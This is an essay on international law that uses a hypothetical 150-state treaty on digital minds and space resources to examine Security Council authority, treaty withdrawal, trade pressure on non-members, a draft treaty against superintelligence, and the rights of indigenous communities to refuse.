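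A permanent member can also use the veto to weaken a treaty for states that have joined it. The United States refused to join the International Criminal Court, and in June 2002 it vetoed the renewal of the UN mission in Bosnia because it wanted its peacekeepers protected from the court. Two weeks later the Council passed Resolution 1422, which asked the court not to pursue peacekeepers from non-member countries for a year. Canada, Brazil, New Zealand, South Africa and many other states objected. The Council renewed the exemption once, and the United States gave up seeking another renewal in 2004. The permanent member could similarly block unrelated peacekeeping missions until the 150 exempted its companies from inspection.

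Supporters of the Council can answer that its authority rests on consent. Members agreed in the Charter that it "acts on their behalf", and they knew about the veto when they joined. This is a good reason to obey the Council in an emergency, but a weaker reason to accept general legislation, which few governments could have foreseen in 1945 or when they gained independence. A state's continued membership is also weak evidence that it accepts a particular rule, because it would lose so much by leaving the UN.

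Inequality is the more serious objection. Nine Council members can bind 193 states if no permanent member vetoes the resolution, while the settlement's 150 members have no power to bind the other 43. A larger vote does not fully solve this, since all fifteen members supported Resolution 1540 and Pakistan still had a fair complaint about who would escape supervision. People can accept a powerful legislature more easily when its members live under the laws they make, but the permanent members can decide case by case whether to live under theirs. Digital minds have no seat on the Council.

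The Council might still be justified in imposing a narrow version of clause 3 if uncontrolled copying was about to cause a war and there was no time to negotiate. It should hear the objector first, apply the same limits to government laboratories in the permanent member's territory, and let the rule expire unless the Council votes to renew it. The permanent member would probably veto a text that limited those laboratories. If the other members exempted them to win its vote, the objector would be legally bound by the rule but would have good reason to deny that the Council had any moral right to impose it.

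## Leaving a treaty or never joining it

Many treaties let a state withdraw after giving notice. The United States has left the Paris Agreement on climate change this way twice, most recently in January 2026. If the example settlement had a similar exit clause, any of its 150 members could leave, although some of their duties would outlast their membership. A state that left would become an outsider like the 43 that never joined, and the remaining members could put the same pressure on it.

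### When a state may withdraw

Under Article 54 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a state may withdraw by following the treaty's own exit clause, or at any time if all the parties consent. If the treaty has no exit clause, a state may not withdraw under Article 56 unless it can show that the parties meant to allow withdrawal or that the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. A state withdrawing on either ground must give at least twelve months' notice.

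This rule came up in August 1997, when North Korea tried to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects free speech, fair trials and similar rights. The Covenant has no exit clause, and the UN Secretary-General replied that withdrawal did not appear possible unless every party agreed. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, pointed to the nature of the treaty, saying that its rights belong to the people living in a country, who keep them whatever their government later decides. North Korea eventually resumed reporting to the Committee.

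The UN Charter has no exit clause (Finke, 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*). But the governments that drafted it recorded in 1945 that the UN would not force a state to stay if exceptional circumstances led it to withdraw, which is good evidence that they meant to allow exit. Indonesia announced in January 1965 that it was leaving and came back in September 1966. The UN treated its absence as a pause in cooperation, so Indonesia did not have to reapply.

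If the settlement had no exit clause, its members could argue about which of these treaties it resembled. Clause 1, the ban on cruelty and forced labour, is close to a human rights treaty. Clause 4, the payments into a common fund, is more like a financial arrangement that a government would expect to be able to end. A state couldn't drop clause 4 and keep clause 1, because Article 44 requires a withdrawing state to leave the whole treaty unless the treaty provides otherwise. The drafters could avoid the argument by putting clause 1 in a separate treaty that forbids withdrawal.

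A state with no right to withdraw may still try to rely on Article 62, which covers a fundamental change of circumstances. The article applies only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms their remaining obligations. Courts rarely accept this argument. Hungary agreed with Czechoslovakia in 1977 to build dams on the Danube, then tried to end the treaty in 1992. It cited the fall of communism, the project's shrinking economic value and new knowledge about environmental damage. In 1997 the International Court of Justice held that these changes did not justify ending the treaty.

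Finke suggests that a treaty limiting AI might meet the test if a state outside it gained a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the treaty's members had. But anyone negotiating such a treaty would foresee this, as Finke does. The departing state would have the same problem if it blamed competition from the permanent member, since everybody knew from the start that the permanent member had not joined.

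### North Korea and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections. Article X lets a party withdraw if it "decides" that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give the other parties and the Security Council three months' notice and explain those events.

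North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. By early 1993 international inspectors suspected that it had made more plutonium than it had declared, and they demanded access to two sites. On 12 March North Korea gave notice of withdrawal, citing that demand and a military exercise by the United States and South Korea. On 11 June, one day before the notice would have taken effect, it suspended its withdrawal after talks with the United States.

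On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving the treaty after all, effective the next day. According to Finke, it gave as its reasons hostile American policy and a resolution by the inspectors' agency. North Korea argued that it didn't have to wait another three months because all but one day of the notice period had already run in 1993.

The Vienna Convention gives little support to the argument that a state can pause its notice of withdrawal. Article 68 allows a state to revoke a notice before it takes effect, but it has no procedure for pausing one. If pausing were possible, any state could give notice, pause it on the last day, and remain able to leave overnight from then on. The other parties would lose the warning that the notice period is supposed to give them.

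That objection delays North Korea's exit by only three months, to April 2003, if its 2003 announcement counted as a new notice. A government that still regards North Korea as a member has to show that the notice never took effect, perhaps because a state already in breach may not withdraw to escape the consequences. Article X has no such exception, and it lets each state decide whether its supreme interests are at risk. The parties have never settled the matter. According to Finke, the UN does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate, and the United States considers North Korea to be violating the treaty. The officials who chaired later treaty meetings kept North Korea's nameplate themselves so that nobody had to rule on whether to display it.

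North Korea tested a nuclear weapon on 9 October 2006. Five days later the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1718 under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. The Council demanded that North Korea retract its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, banned trade with it in heavy weapons and luxury goods, and ordered it to give up its nuclear weapons and meet the obligations of a party to the treaty. After that, it hardly mattered whether the withdrawal was valid, because North Korea owed much the same duties under the Charter, but it has since tested five more weapons.

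The example settlement could prevent a dispute over pausing a withdrawal notice with one sentence saying that a suspended notice period starts again from the beginning. It would be harder to stop a state from using its membership to prepare for leaving. The state might accept digital minds, hardware and training from other members for ten years, then give notice and keep everything it had gained.

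### American withdrawal from the climate treaties

The Paris Agreement of 2015 is easier to leave. Under Article 28, once the agreement has been in force for a party for three years, that party may withdraw by giving a year's notice, without having to give a reason. The United States first left in November 2020 and rejoined on 19 February 2021, according to Harvard Law School's tracker of American climate policy. The United Nations' official notice of the second withdrawal, *United States of America* (2025), dates the notification to 27 January 2025 and the exit to 27 January 2026. No other country has left the agreement.

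The United States is also leaving the parent treaty, the 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change. It gave notice on 27 February 2026, and the withdrawal takes effect on 27 February 2027, according to the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026). Until then, it has duties under the convention, such as reporting its emissions.

On 23 July 2025, between the two American notices, the International Court of Justice gave an advisory opinion on what states must do about climate change. The case drew record participation from governments and international organisations, according to IISD's *International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on the Obligations of States* (2025). The Court found that customary international law, as well as the climate treaties, requires states to prevent significant harm to the environment and to cooperate in protecting it. These customary duties are the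 same for every state, whether or not it has joined the treaties. Foster observes in *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States* that they will therefore still bind the United States after it leaves.

Under a long-standing rule in Article 43 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that withdraws from a treaty keeps any duty it would have under international law without the treaty. In its climate opinion, the International Court of Justice reasoned that a state that fully complies with the climate treaties in good faith probably meets most of its duties under customary law too. A state outside the treaties may also meet those duties by cooperating with the members in an equivalent way. If it doesn't cooperate in this way, it has "the full burden of demonstrating" that its policies comply with customary law.

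Normally a state that alleges a breach has to prove it. The Court's approach therefore puts outsiders at a disadvantage, even though they are free not to join. They still don't have to carry out the treaty, since an outsider could cut its emissions by its own methods and defend the results. The Court also said that states need not conclude treaties, so long as they make good-faith efforts to find some form of collective action. But an outsider that has done very little will struggle to defend itself, and the obvious comparison will be with what the treaty's members have done.

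The opinion isn't binding, and the American government rejects much of it. On 20 May 2026 the General Assembly backed the opinion by 141 votes to 8, with 28 abstentions. allAfrica (2026) lists the opponents as Belarus, Iran, Israel, Liberia, Russia, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Yemen.

A similar ruling on digital minds would help the 150 a great deal, but a court would have less to build on. States have accepted for decades that a country may not let activities on its territory seriously damage its neighbours. In 1941, an arbitration tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes from a smelter that had harmed farms in the United States. Mistreating a digital mind on a private server doesn't damage a neighbour in that way. The duty to prevent harm fits Clause 3, the limit on copying, better. If one country's uncontrolled copying threatened to overwhelm other countries' networks or labour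 markets, those countries could argue that the duty already applied, and that an outsider with no limits of its own had to explain why its conduct was safe.

### How the ozone treaty put pressure on outsiders

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Countries that stayed outside would have benefited without giving up the chemicals, and their factories could have taken over production that members gave up. The protocol therefore restricted trade with non-parties. From 1990, members could not import the controlled chemicals from non-parties, and from 1993, members could not export the chemicals to them. Members also agreed to ban imports of certain products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A non-party could avoid the restrictions by showing that it complied with the protocol.

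Every member of the United Nations has joined the Montreal Protocol, and Finke reports that none has ever left. The economist Scott Barrett argued that this is partly because the protocol restricts trade with non-members, which made staying out more expensive as membership grew. Eventually staying out cost more than joining, so the remaining states had a reason to join whatever they thought of the ozone layer.

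Suppose, for illustration, that a state loses 3 units by joining a treaty. If it stays out, every member restricts trade with it, and it loses 0.04 units per member. With *n* members, staying out means losing 0.04*n* units, which equals the loss from joining when *n* = 75. The state does better to stay out if there are fewer than 75 members and to join if there are more. The treaty's own benefits don't affect this choice if outsiders receive them anyway.

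The same argument applies to members considering leaving. If only 60 states have joined, a member that leaves saves 3 units and loses only 2.36 to restrictions from the other 59. It therefore leaves, which gives the next state even more reason to leave, and the treaty collapses. With these figures, a treaty should not take effect until at least 77 states have joined, because only then does each member lose more than 3 units by leaving. The Montreal Protocol had a similar threshold. It could enter into force only after ratification by at least eleven parties that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's estimated 1986 consumption of the chemicals it controlled.

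States lose different amounts from trade restrictions. A large country that makes most of what it needs might lose only 0.01 units for each member. The table compares it with the ordinary state, assuming that both would lose 3 units by joining.

| Members | Ordinary state's loss from staying out | Self-sufficient state's loss from staying out |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| 75 | 3.0 | 0.75 |
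| 150 | 6.0 | 1.5 |
| 192 | 7.68 | 1.92 |

Joining would not be worthwhile for the self-sufficient state until the treaty had 300 members, and the United Nations has only 193. The 150 members could pay it to join, but they would have to offer more than 1.5 units. Payments also mattered for the ozone treaty, which China and India joined only after its members had agreed in 1990 to set up a fund to cover developing countries' costs. Trade restrictions alone therefore don't explain the treaty's universal membership. The chemical industry had also started to develop substitutes, which made joining cheaper.

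Trade pressure can also fail if outsiders trade enough with one another to make up for what they lose, or if smugglers get round the ban, as they did with ozone-destroying chemicals in the 1990s. Members may also drop the restrictions if they are hurt more than the outsider. The ozone treaty was less exposed to this problem because its import ban protected members' own companies from cheaper competitors that still used the old chemicals. Companies that had stopped using forced digital labour would probably welcome a ban on services from countries that still allowed it.

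With 150 members, the example settlement would be well past the tipping point in this calculation. The objector would lose 6 units by staying out and 3 by joining, so it might sign a treaty it had opposed since the first draft. The permanent member, if it were the self-sufficient state, would still stay out. Real losses would depend heavily on which countries had joined, since a ban by the main producers of computer chips would hurt far more than one by fifty countries that make none. Even if every state joined, that would not show that every government thought the terms were fair, since some would have joined to avoid the greater losses from staying out.

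### A draft treaty that would use force against outsiders

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that studies risks from AI, have drafted a treaty that is much harsher on outsiders. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is meant to halt dangerous AI development and does not divide resources between humans and digital minds. The researchers believe that building an AI far better than humans at every mental task, with present methods and knowledge, could kill everyone. They propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban the largest training runs, restrict some research and keep AI chips in monitored facilities. No government has adopted the draft, and the researchers acknowledge that the political will for it doesn't exist yet.

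Only members could own or operate AI chips that might lead to superintelligence if left unsupervised. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the equipment for making them, to non-members. Non-members could still remotely rent chips located in member countries, where monitors would check how the chips were used, although Scher and colleagues say that members could ban this too. As with the Montreal Protocol, the restrictions both contain the danger and give states a reason to join.

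If an outsider tried to build superintelligence, the draft would permit members to take "Protective Actions". In most cases they would first try sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. As a last resort they could sabotage the project through computer networks, seize chips or attack data centres. They could not use an attack to take territory or overthrow a government, and they would have to state publicly what would make them stop. An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would review each action afterwards.

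Scher and colleagues base this power on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. That article applies "if an armed attack occurs", and governments disagree about how far it allows a state to strike first. Training an AI is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense, so members would have to argue that the danger was too great and too sudden to wait for one. Members could promise not to object to one another's strikes, but under the rule in Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, their treaty could not take away an outsider's right not to be attacked. The draft cites the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent, but the fact that states sometimes use force in this way does not show that it is lawful.

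A member could leave the coalition if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests, the same test as in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It would have to give twelve months' notice and, during that time, hand over or permanently disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment, while inspectors confirmed that it could no longer build dangerous AI. After leaving, it could still face attack if it tried to build such AI. Scher and colleagues say they found no real precedent for the surrender of chips. They cite Resolution 1718 as a precedent for acting against a state that has left, but admit that the consequences did not stop North Korea. The resolution supports sanctions ordered by the Security Council, not a strike by individual states.

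The timing of the chip surrender is clever, because a state that has given notice is bound by the treaty until the notice expires, so refusing to hand over its chips would be a breach. But the threat of losing all its chips might also persuade a cautious government never to join. That government would have another reason to hesitate, because the Executive Council could amend the treaty by consensus, while other members could only make suggestions. Two countries could change the terms, and the government could not refuse the changes without giving up its computing industry.

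The case for using force against outsiders depends on everyone being in danger. If a single superintelligence anywhere could kill all humans, each country has an interest in stopping every other country from building one. But a state that takes more than its share of the asteroids doesn't threaten anyone's survival. The 150 could reasonably copy the refusal to sell chips, especially to countries that torture digital minds, but the argument for the draft treaty wouldn't justify bombing a mining company.

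### How much notice a leaving state should give

Finke, a researcher at ETH Zürich, reviewed how comparable treaties end. None of them sets conditions for ending once it has achieved its purpose, and their provisions for ending mainly cover a state that wants to leave early. The table lists most of the treaties, with the notice periods in their texts. Finke gives six months for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the treaty requires three.

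| Treaty | Notice | Must the state give a special reason? | Who has used the clause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | Two years | No | Japan, which ended the treaty for everyone |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Three months | Yes | North Korea |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Three months | Yes | Nobody |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Six months | Yes | The United States, which left in 2002 |
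| Montreal Protocol (1987) | One year, after an initial four years | No | Nobody |
| Paris Agreement (2015) | One year, after an initial three years | No | The United States, twice |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | Twelve months, longer if the state is at war | Yes | Nobody |

Finke recommends that a treaty limiting AI allow members to withdraw only in extraordinary circumstances and with four months' notice. The notice period is based on a scenario in which a country outside the treaty suddenly obtains enough chips to catch up with the members. The fastest construction of a leading AI data centre so far took about four months, so members with a longer notice period might fall behind before they were free to respond. Finke adds that four months is fairly short by past standards, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in an earlier study. Finke would omit the withdrawal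 clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up.

Scher and colleagues chose a twelve-month notice period because the remaining members need time to find a departing state's chips and check that it has given them up. Finke was worried instead about a state that never joined, and wanted members to be able to react to it quickly. Finke also assumes that members can't switch off one another's hardware, so a state that feels trapped might break the treaty. The other members would then lose little by allowing a short notice period, because a long one would not keep that state in the treaty anyway.

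Finke also proposes that the whole agreement end after five years unless the parties have agreed on conditions for relaxing its limits or extended it for another two years. A regular expiry date would suit clause 3, since the right limit on copying depends on technology that will change. It would be a poor choice for clause 1, because digital minds would lose their protection from cruelty whenever the parties failed to agree on an extension.

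The notice a state must give before leaving should be closer to twelve months than to four. Digital minds in its data centres would lose the settlement's protection on the day it left, and those that wanted to leave would need time to arrange for other countries to run them. Moving a program can take minutes, but finding enough hardware and agreeing on who will pay for it could take months. The settlement could require a departing state to let these minds transfer abroad during the notice period, just as the draft treaty requires it to surrender its chips. The state would also have to delete the copies it kept, because otherwise those copies would remain captive.

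### What the leaver would still owe

Suppose the settlement allows withdrawal on twelve months' notice, and a state follows that procedure. Under Article 70 of the Vienna Convention, unless the treaty provides otherwise, withdrawal releases the state from further performance. It does not affect any right, obligation or legal situation that carrying out the treaty has already created for the parties, so each clause of the settlement would have some effect that outlasts the withdrawal.

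| Clause | What ends | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Ban on cruelty and forced labour | The duty under the treaty | The same duty under custom or a peremptory norm, if one has formed; responsibility for earlier abuse |
| 2. Division of space | The duty to respect the 90/10 split in future | Completed transfers, as between the states |
| 3. Limits on copying | The limits | Responsibility for illegal copies made before exit |
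| 4. Payments | Future contributions | Unpaid contributions from before exit |

The leaver could not reclaim its past contributions, and it could not avoid a claim for earlier breaches by resigning before anyone brought one. Security Council Resolution 1887 of 2009 likewise affirmed that a state remains responsible for violations of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that it committed before withdrawing.

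Leaving may also lose a state more than it saves. In the invented calculation, an ordinary state that left would face trade restrictions from the other 149 members and lose 5.96 units to save 3. It would probably stay unless a new government cared more about the principle than the loss. A large self-sufficient state would lose only 1.49 units, so it could comfortably leave. It could even leave and rejoin as elections changed its government, as the United States has done with the Paris Agreement, which would make it an unreliable source of long-term payments.

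### Can the leaver take back what digital minds have received?

A departing member's obligations depend partly on how far a transfer has gone. If the settlement's members have promised digital minds 90% of all asteroids but assigned none, the departing member can probably stop respecting the division once it has left. If they have registered a particular asteroid as the property of a group of minds, the departing member has accepted that title in its dealings with the other members, who can insist under Article 70 that the title still stands.

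Digital minds could not rely on this protection themselves, even if the law treated them as persons. Article 70 preserves the rights and legal situations "of the parties", and the parties are states. The International Law Commission explained in 1966 that the provision was not concerned with the vested interests of individuals. Digital minds would need one of the remaining 149 states to object on their behalf, and those states might let the matter go in exchange for a trade deal.

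A boundary has stronger protection. Libya and France, which then ruled Chad, agreed on a border in a 1955 treaty that either side could end after twenty years. Libya later occupied part of the area and claimed that no border existed. In 1994 the International Court of Justice ruled for Chad and held that an agreed boundary remains in force even if the treaty that created it ends. Article 62 also prevents states from citing changed circumstances to leave a treaty that establishes a boundary. No state may own territory in space, so the 90/10 division would not be a boundary, but the drafters could achieve the same result by stating that completed transfers are permanent even if a member leaves.

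The leaver might argue that its consent was never valid. Under Article 48, a state can invoke an error about a fact that it assumed to be true and that was essential to its consent. If later research showed that the supposed digital minds had never been conscious, the leaver could say that it had given away property to machines with no interests. If this argument succeeded, Article 69 would allow the leaver to ask the other parties to restore, as far as possible, the position that would have existed without the treaty. But Article 48 does not help a state that had reason to suspect the error. Scientists disagree about machine consciousness now, and they would probably still disagree when the leaver signed. A state would do better to negotiate a clause, before it joins, that says what happens to the property if the evidence changes.

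Even a permanent title would not protect everything that digital minds owned. A state has the most practical control over property on its own territory, where it could pass a law to confiscate the minds' data centres. International law limits how a government may treat foreigners' property, but it protects the property of the country's own residents less, and the minds might not count as citizens of any country. It would be safer to have an international body hold their assets and to spread most of the hardware across several countries, because minds that ran entirely on servers in a state that left the treaty would depend on that state for electricity, even if they owned an asteroid.

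## Whether a community within a state can refuse

A state that dislikes the example settlement can refuse to join or, if the text allows it, withdraw, but a community inside a member state can do neither. Article 29 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties normally makes a treaty binding on each party across its whole territory, and Article 27 bars a government from using its domestic law as an excuse for breaking one. A community that rejects the settlement therefore needs a right of its own against the government that signed it. Indigenous peoples have the strongest claim to such a right, and the Inter-American Court of Human Rights has applied it to people who refuse all contact with the state they live in.

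### Two peoples who avoid everyone else

The Tagaeri and Taromenane live by hunting, fishing and gathering in the Amazon forest of Ecuador. They avoid outsiders, although many of their relatives, the Waorani, have been in contact with the rest of the country since the 1950s. In 1999 Ecuador declared part of the Tagaeri and Taromenane's land an "intangible zone", permanently closed to oil drilling, mining and logging. The decree gave officials 120 days to draw the boundaries, but they took almost eight years. When they finished in January 2007, they added a buffer ten kilometres wide.

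The region is rich in oil. In 2007 the government offered to leave three oilfields in Yasuní National Park untouched if other countries contributed money. Few did, and in 2013 the government dropped the offer and obtained a declaration that drilling there was in the national interest. The declaration excluded the zone, but the isolated groups move with the seasons, and people reported signs of them outside it.

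In 2003 nine Waorani killed 12 to 26 Taromenane, according to the Court's official summary. In March 2013 Taromenane speared a Waorani couple to death, and later that month the couple's relatives killed 30 to 50 people in revenge. The attackers carried off two sisters, aged about six and two, and gave them to separate Waorani families. Officials knew a reprisal was likely but took no effective action.

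The Inter-American Court decided *Caso Pueblos Indígenas Tagaeri y Taromenane Vs. Ecuador* (2024) in September 2024. The judgment was notified on 13 March 2025, according to the Court's press release, *For the First Time, the I/A Court H.R. Rules on the Scope* (2025). The Court held that Ecuador had violated the two peoples' rights to collective property, self-determination and life, among others. Three of the seven judges dissented at least in part, including the Court's president, Hernández López (2024), who partly disagreed in *Voto parcialmente disidente de Jueza Nancy Hernández López* with the findings on health, food, housing and a healthy environment.

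### How the Court interpreted their refusal

A government would normally consult an indigenous people before approving a project on its land. Here, consultation would have meant forcing contact on people with little immunity to outside diseases. The Court therefore replaced the duty to consult with a principle of no contact. Whenever a project or decision might affect isolated peoples, the state must respect their decision to stay isolated and stop others from violating it. The Court relied on 2012 UN guidelines, which describe isolation as one way of exercising self-determination. It also cited the Inter-American Commission, which brings cases to the Court. The Commission infers that isolated peoples do not consent from the fact that they visibly reject outsiders on their land and keep apart from everyone else.

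It is debatable whether this is a choice. The Taromenane may hide because they are afraid, and they can't have weighed an oil project that nobody has described to them. The better argument for the Court's approach is that one possible mistake is much worse than the other. If officials wrongly assume that an isolated people refuses contact, that people stays as it is and can approach them later. If they wrongly assume that it agrees, an epidemic could destroy it. The UN guidelines accept that isolated peoples may come to want contact, so their refusal need not be permanent.

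The Court also held that Ecuador had to act to prevent serious or irreversible damage to the isolated groups, including contact itself, even without scientific certainty that drilling would harm them. Ecuador failed to do so because it approved drilling without taking account of reported sightings. Völkerrechtsblog's *Precaution as Obligation?* (2025) calls the Court's approach bold because it treated precaution as an enforceable duty and not merely as an aid to interpretation.

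The state may enter or exploit an intangible zone only under exceptions that the law clearly defines, and only to protect the isolated people better or to deal with an exceptional emergency. The measures it takes must also be proportionate. A government that wanted oil money to pay its share of the settlement's common fund would not meet this test.

### What Ecuador had to do

In August 2023, 59% of Ecuadorian voters chose to leave the oil under Block 43, part of Yasuní, in the ground. The Court gave the government one year to carry out that decision and ban drilling there. It also told Ecuador to plan the removal of oil equipment from the buffer around the intangible zone, where removal would not damage the environment.

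A new commission, which had to include Waorani members, was to report every two years on signs of isolated people near the zone. If it confirmed their presence outside the zone for more than two years, it would recommend new boundaries. Isolated peoples can't hire a lawyer without ending their isolation, so Ecuador also had to create a legal procedure through which others could defend them. Ecuadorian judges had earlier rejected several cases because they thought the people bringing them had no standing.

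The one-year deadline for ending the drilling passed in March 2026. That August, Waorani protesters were still demanding that the government dismantle the oil block faster, according to La República's *Indígenas Waorani de Ecuador exigen cumplir con cierre de bloque petrolero* (2026). *Three Years After Ecuador’s Historic Yasuní Vote, the Oil Still Flows* (2026), from the campaign group Amazon Watch, reported in September that production continued. Neither the international judgment nor the national majority on the isolated peoples' side had stopped it.

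### Does consent amount to a veto?

The two 1966 human rights covenants, on civil and political rights and on economic, social and cultural rights, begin with the same article. It gives all peoples the right of self-determination, which means that they decide their own political status and pursue their own development. It also provides that "in no case may a people be deprived of its own means of subsistence." A government could not justify selling a people's fishing grounds by saying that it needed the money for its clause 4 payments into the common fund.

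This rule is hard to enforce. In 1990 the UN Human Rights Committee considered a complaint from the Lubicon Lake Band, a Cree people in Alberta whose land had filled with oil and gas wells. The Committee said that individuals could not use its complaints procedure to claim self-determination, but it found that Canada had violated the right of minorities to enjoy their own culture.

The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples is more specific but not a treaty. The General Assembly adopted it in 2007 by 143 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions, and the four opponents (Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) later endorsed it. Under Article 32, states must consult indigenous peoples "in order to obtain their free and informed consent" before approving projects that affect their land. Lawyers call this standard free, prior and informed consent, meaning that the people must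 be able to answer without pressure, before the government decides, and with enough information to understand the plan.

Many governments think that Article 32 obliges them to seek agreement but not to obtain it. The United States took this position when it endorsed the Declaration in 2010. The drafting history supports this reading, because a 1994 draft would have let indigenous peoples require states to obtain their consent, but the final text does not. Supporters of a veto answer that asking for consent is pointless if a refusal changes nothing. They can also cite Article 10, which forbids relocating indigenous peoples without their consent.

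The Inter-American Court took a middle position in *Saramaka v. Suriname* (2007). The Saramaka are descended from Africans who escaped slavery on plantations and made peace with the Dutch colonists in 1762. Suriname had licensed logging and mining on their land. The Court said that the state could allow such projects if it first had their effects assessed, consulted the Saramaka and gave them a reasonable share of the benefits. For large projects with a major impact on Saramaka territory, the state also needed the community's consent.

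A people in the Saramaka's position could therefore refuse a dam that would flood its valley to power digital minds, but it might have to accept a cable across its land. For projects between those extremes, the government would be the first to judge how serious the impact was, and the people might spend years in court challenging that judgement.

These rights belong to indigenous and tribal peoples. A religious commune or an ordinary town that rejected the settlement would have to rely on general rights, such as freedom of religion, and on its members' votes.

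### Could self-determination void the settlement?

Self-determination is on the International Law Commission's list of peremptory norms, and a treaty that conflicts with such a norm is void. Under Article 44 of the Vienna Convention, if the conflict exists when states conclude the treaty, the whole treaty is void, not just the offending clause. The rest can survive only if the norm emerges later and the offending clause is separable. A community that proved that clause 2, the division of space, conflicts with self-determination could therefore also void clause 1, the ban on cruelty to digital minds, for the whole world.

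Judges would be reluctant to do that and could usually avoid it. They could interpret the clause so that no conflict arose, or blame the government for how it carried the clause out. Clause 4, for example, requires a state to pay but does not require it to seize a people's land to raise the money.

Self-determination may also be peremptory only in some situations. In its 2024 opinion on Israel's presence in the Palestinian territories, the International Court of Justice called the right peremptory "in cases of foreign occupation such as the present case". It did not say the same about an indigenous people's right to run its own affairs inside a state.

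A colony or an occupied territory would have a stronger claim. In October 2024 the European Union's Court of Justice ruled against a trade agreement with Morocco as it applied to Western Sahara, because the territory's people had not consented. The court regarded them as a third party to the agreement, much like a state that has not joined a treaty. But it said the EU could have presumed their consent if the agreement had imposed no obligations on them and had given them a specific, substantial benefit from their own resources. The community in the example lives inside an ordinary member state, so it could use this reasoning but would not have the territory's legal status.

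### Taking the territory out of the state

The community might try to become independent. In October 1995 Quebec's voters rejected sovereignty by 50.6% to 49.4%, and the Canadian government later asked the Supreme Court whether the province could secede unilaterally. The Court answered in 1998 that Quebec could not do so under Canadian or international law, but that a clear majority on a clear question would oblige the rest of Canada to negotiate.

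Canada's Supreme Court said that international law gives a right to independence to colonies, to peoples under foreign domination, and perhaps to a people whose state denies it any meaningful self-government. The judges did not decide whether the third group has this right, because Quebecers had held many of Canada's highest offices and clearly did not belong to it. Shortly before Quebec's 1995 independence vote, the Cree of northern Quebec held their own referendum, and 96% voted to stay in Canada. If Quebec had left on the grounds that a majority of Canadians shouldn't decide for it, the Cree could have used the same argument against Quebec.

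Kosovo declared independence from Serbia in February 2008. In 2010 the International Court of Justice advised, by ten votes to four, that the declaration had not violated international law. It found no general rule against declaring independence, but did not decide whether Kosovo had a right to secede. A community could therefore declare independence without breaking international law and still gain no recognition from other states.

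The judges in the Kosovo case noted that the Security Council had condemned a few earlier declarations of independence, including Southern Rhodesia's, because they were connected with unlawful force or other grave breaches of international law, particularly of peremptory norms. If a ban on enslaving digital minds became a peremptory norm, a community that seceded to keep enslaving them could expect a similar response.

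The philosopher Allen Buchanan argues that a group may secede unilaterally only as a remedy for serious injustice. His examples include massive human rights violations, the unjust annexation of the group's territory, and a state's persistent breach of an agreement to let the group govern itself. Other philosophers defend a primary right to secede, which does not depend on any past wrong. Avishai Margalit and Joseph Raz extend this right to groups whose shared culture shapes their members' lives. Christopher Wellman extends it to any group that wants to leave, as long as both the new state and the old one could govern properly.

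Buchanan's main objection to a primary right concerns incentives. If any region with a majority could leave, governments would avoid giving regions their own parliaments, and a regional majority could threaten to secede whenever it lost a vote. Defenders of a primary right compare secession to divorce, which many countries allow without proof that anyone did wrong. But divorce doesn't usually free either spouse to mistreat a third person. With a primary right, any district that found clause 1 expensive could vote to secede, and the digital minds there would lose their protection. Buchanan's theory is safer for them, and it would still let a community leave if the government had, for instance, destroyed the community's land to build data centres.

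A community that became independent might still be bound by the settlement. Under a 1978 convention on state succession, a state that breaks away generally remains bound by the treaties that covered its territory. Only about two dozen states have joined that convention, and lawyers disagree about whether the same rule exists in customary international law.

### Members who want to leave

The political theorist Chandran Kukathas would give communities much more freedom than current law does. In his view, a community has authority over its members because they accept it. He concludes that outsiders should not interfere, even if the community treats its members illiberally, as long as they are free to leave, though leaving need not be easy.

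Susan Moller Okin, a feminist political philosopher, answered that the people with the most reason to leave are often the least able to. In some communities girls get little schooling and marry young, so they have no way to earn a living elsewhere and may never seriously imagine leaving. Many women also want fair treatment without giving up their home and family.

A person who leaves a community can be left with nothing. In 1970 Canada's Supreme Court ruled that former members of a Hutterite colony, a Protestant farming community that holds all property in common, had no right to a share of its assets. The colony had expelled them after they joined another church. Leaving with nothing would be worse for a digital mind, because it would stop running without hardware and couldn't look for work as a person can.

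Even on Kukathas's generous theory, a community that keeps digital minds can't claim exemption from clause 1 while those minds cannot leave. To leave, they would need to know they had somewhere else to go, be able to contact someone outside, and have a computer ready to run them. If the community controlled their only network connection, it could stop them from leaving even after promising that they could go whenever they liked.

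Okin's objection is even stronger for digital minds, because an owner could design one that never wants to leave. Bostrom and Shulman do not think it generally wrong to give an AI particular motives, but they warn against making minds that would probably suffer, including ones that would be glad to have been made. They also suggest that earlier saved versions of a mind could approve or veto later changes to it. This might catch an owner who edited an unhappy worker into a contented one, but it would not help a mind built to be obedient from the start. Outsiders would therefore have to check how the minds were living as well as whether they could leave.

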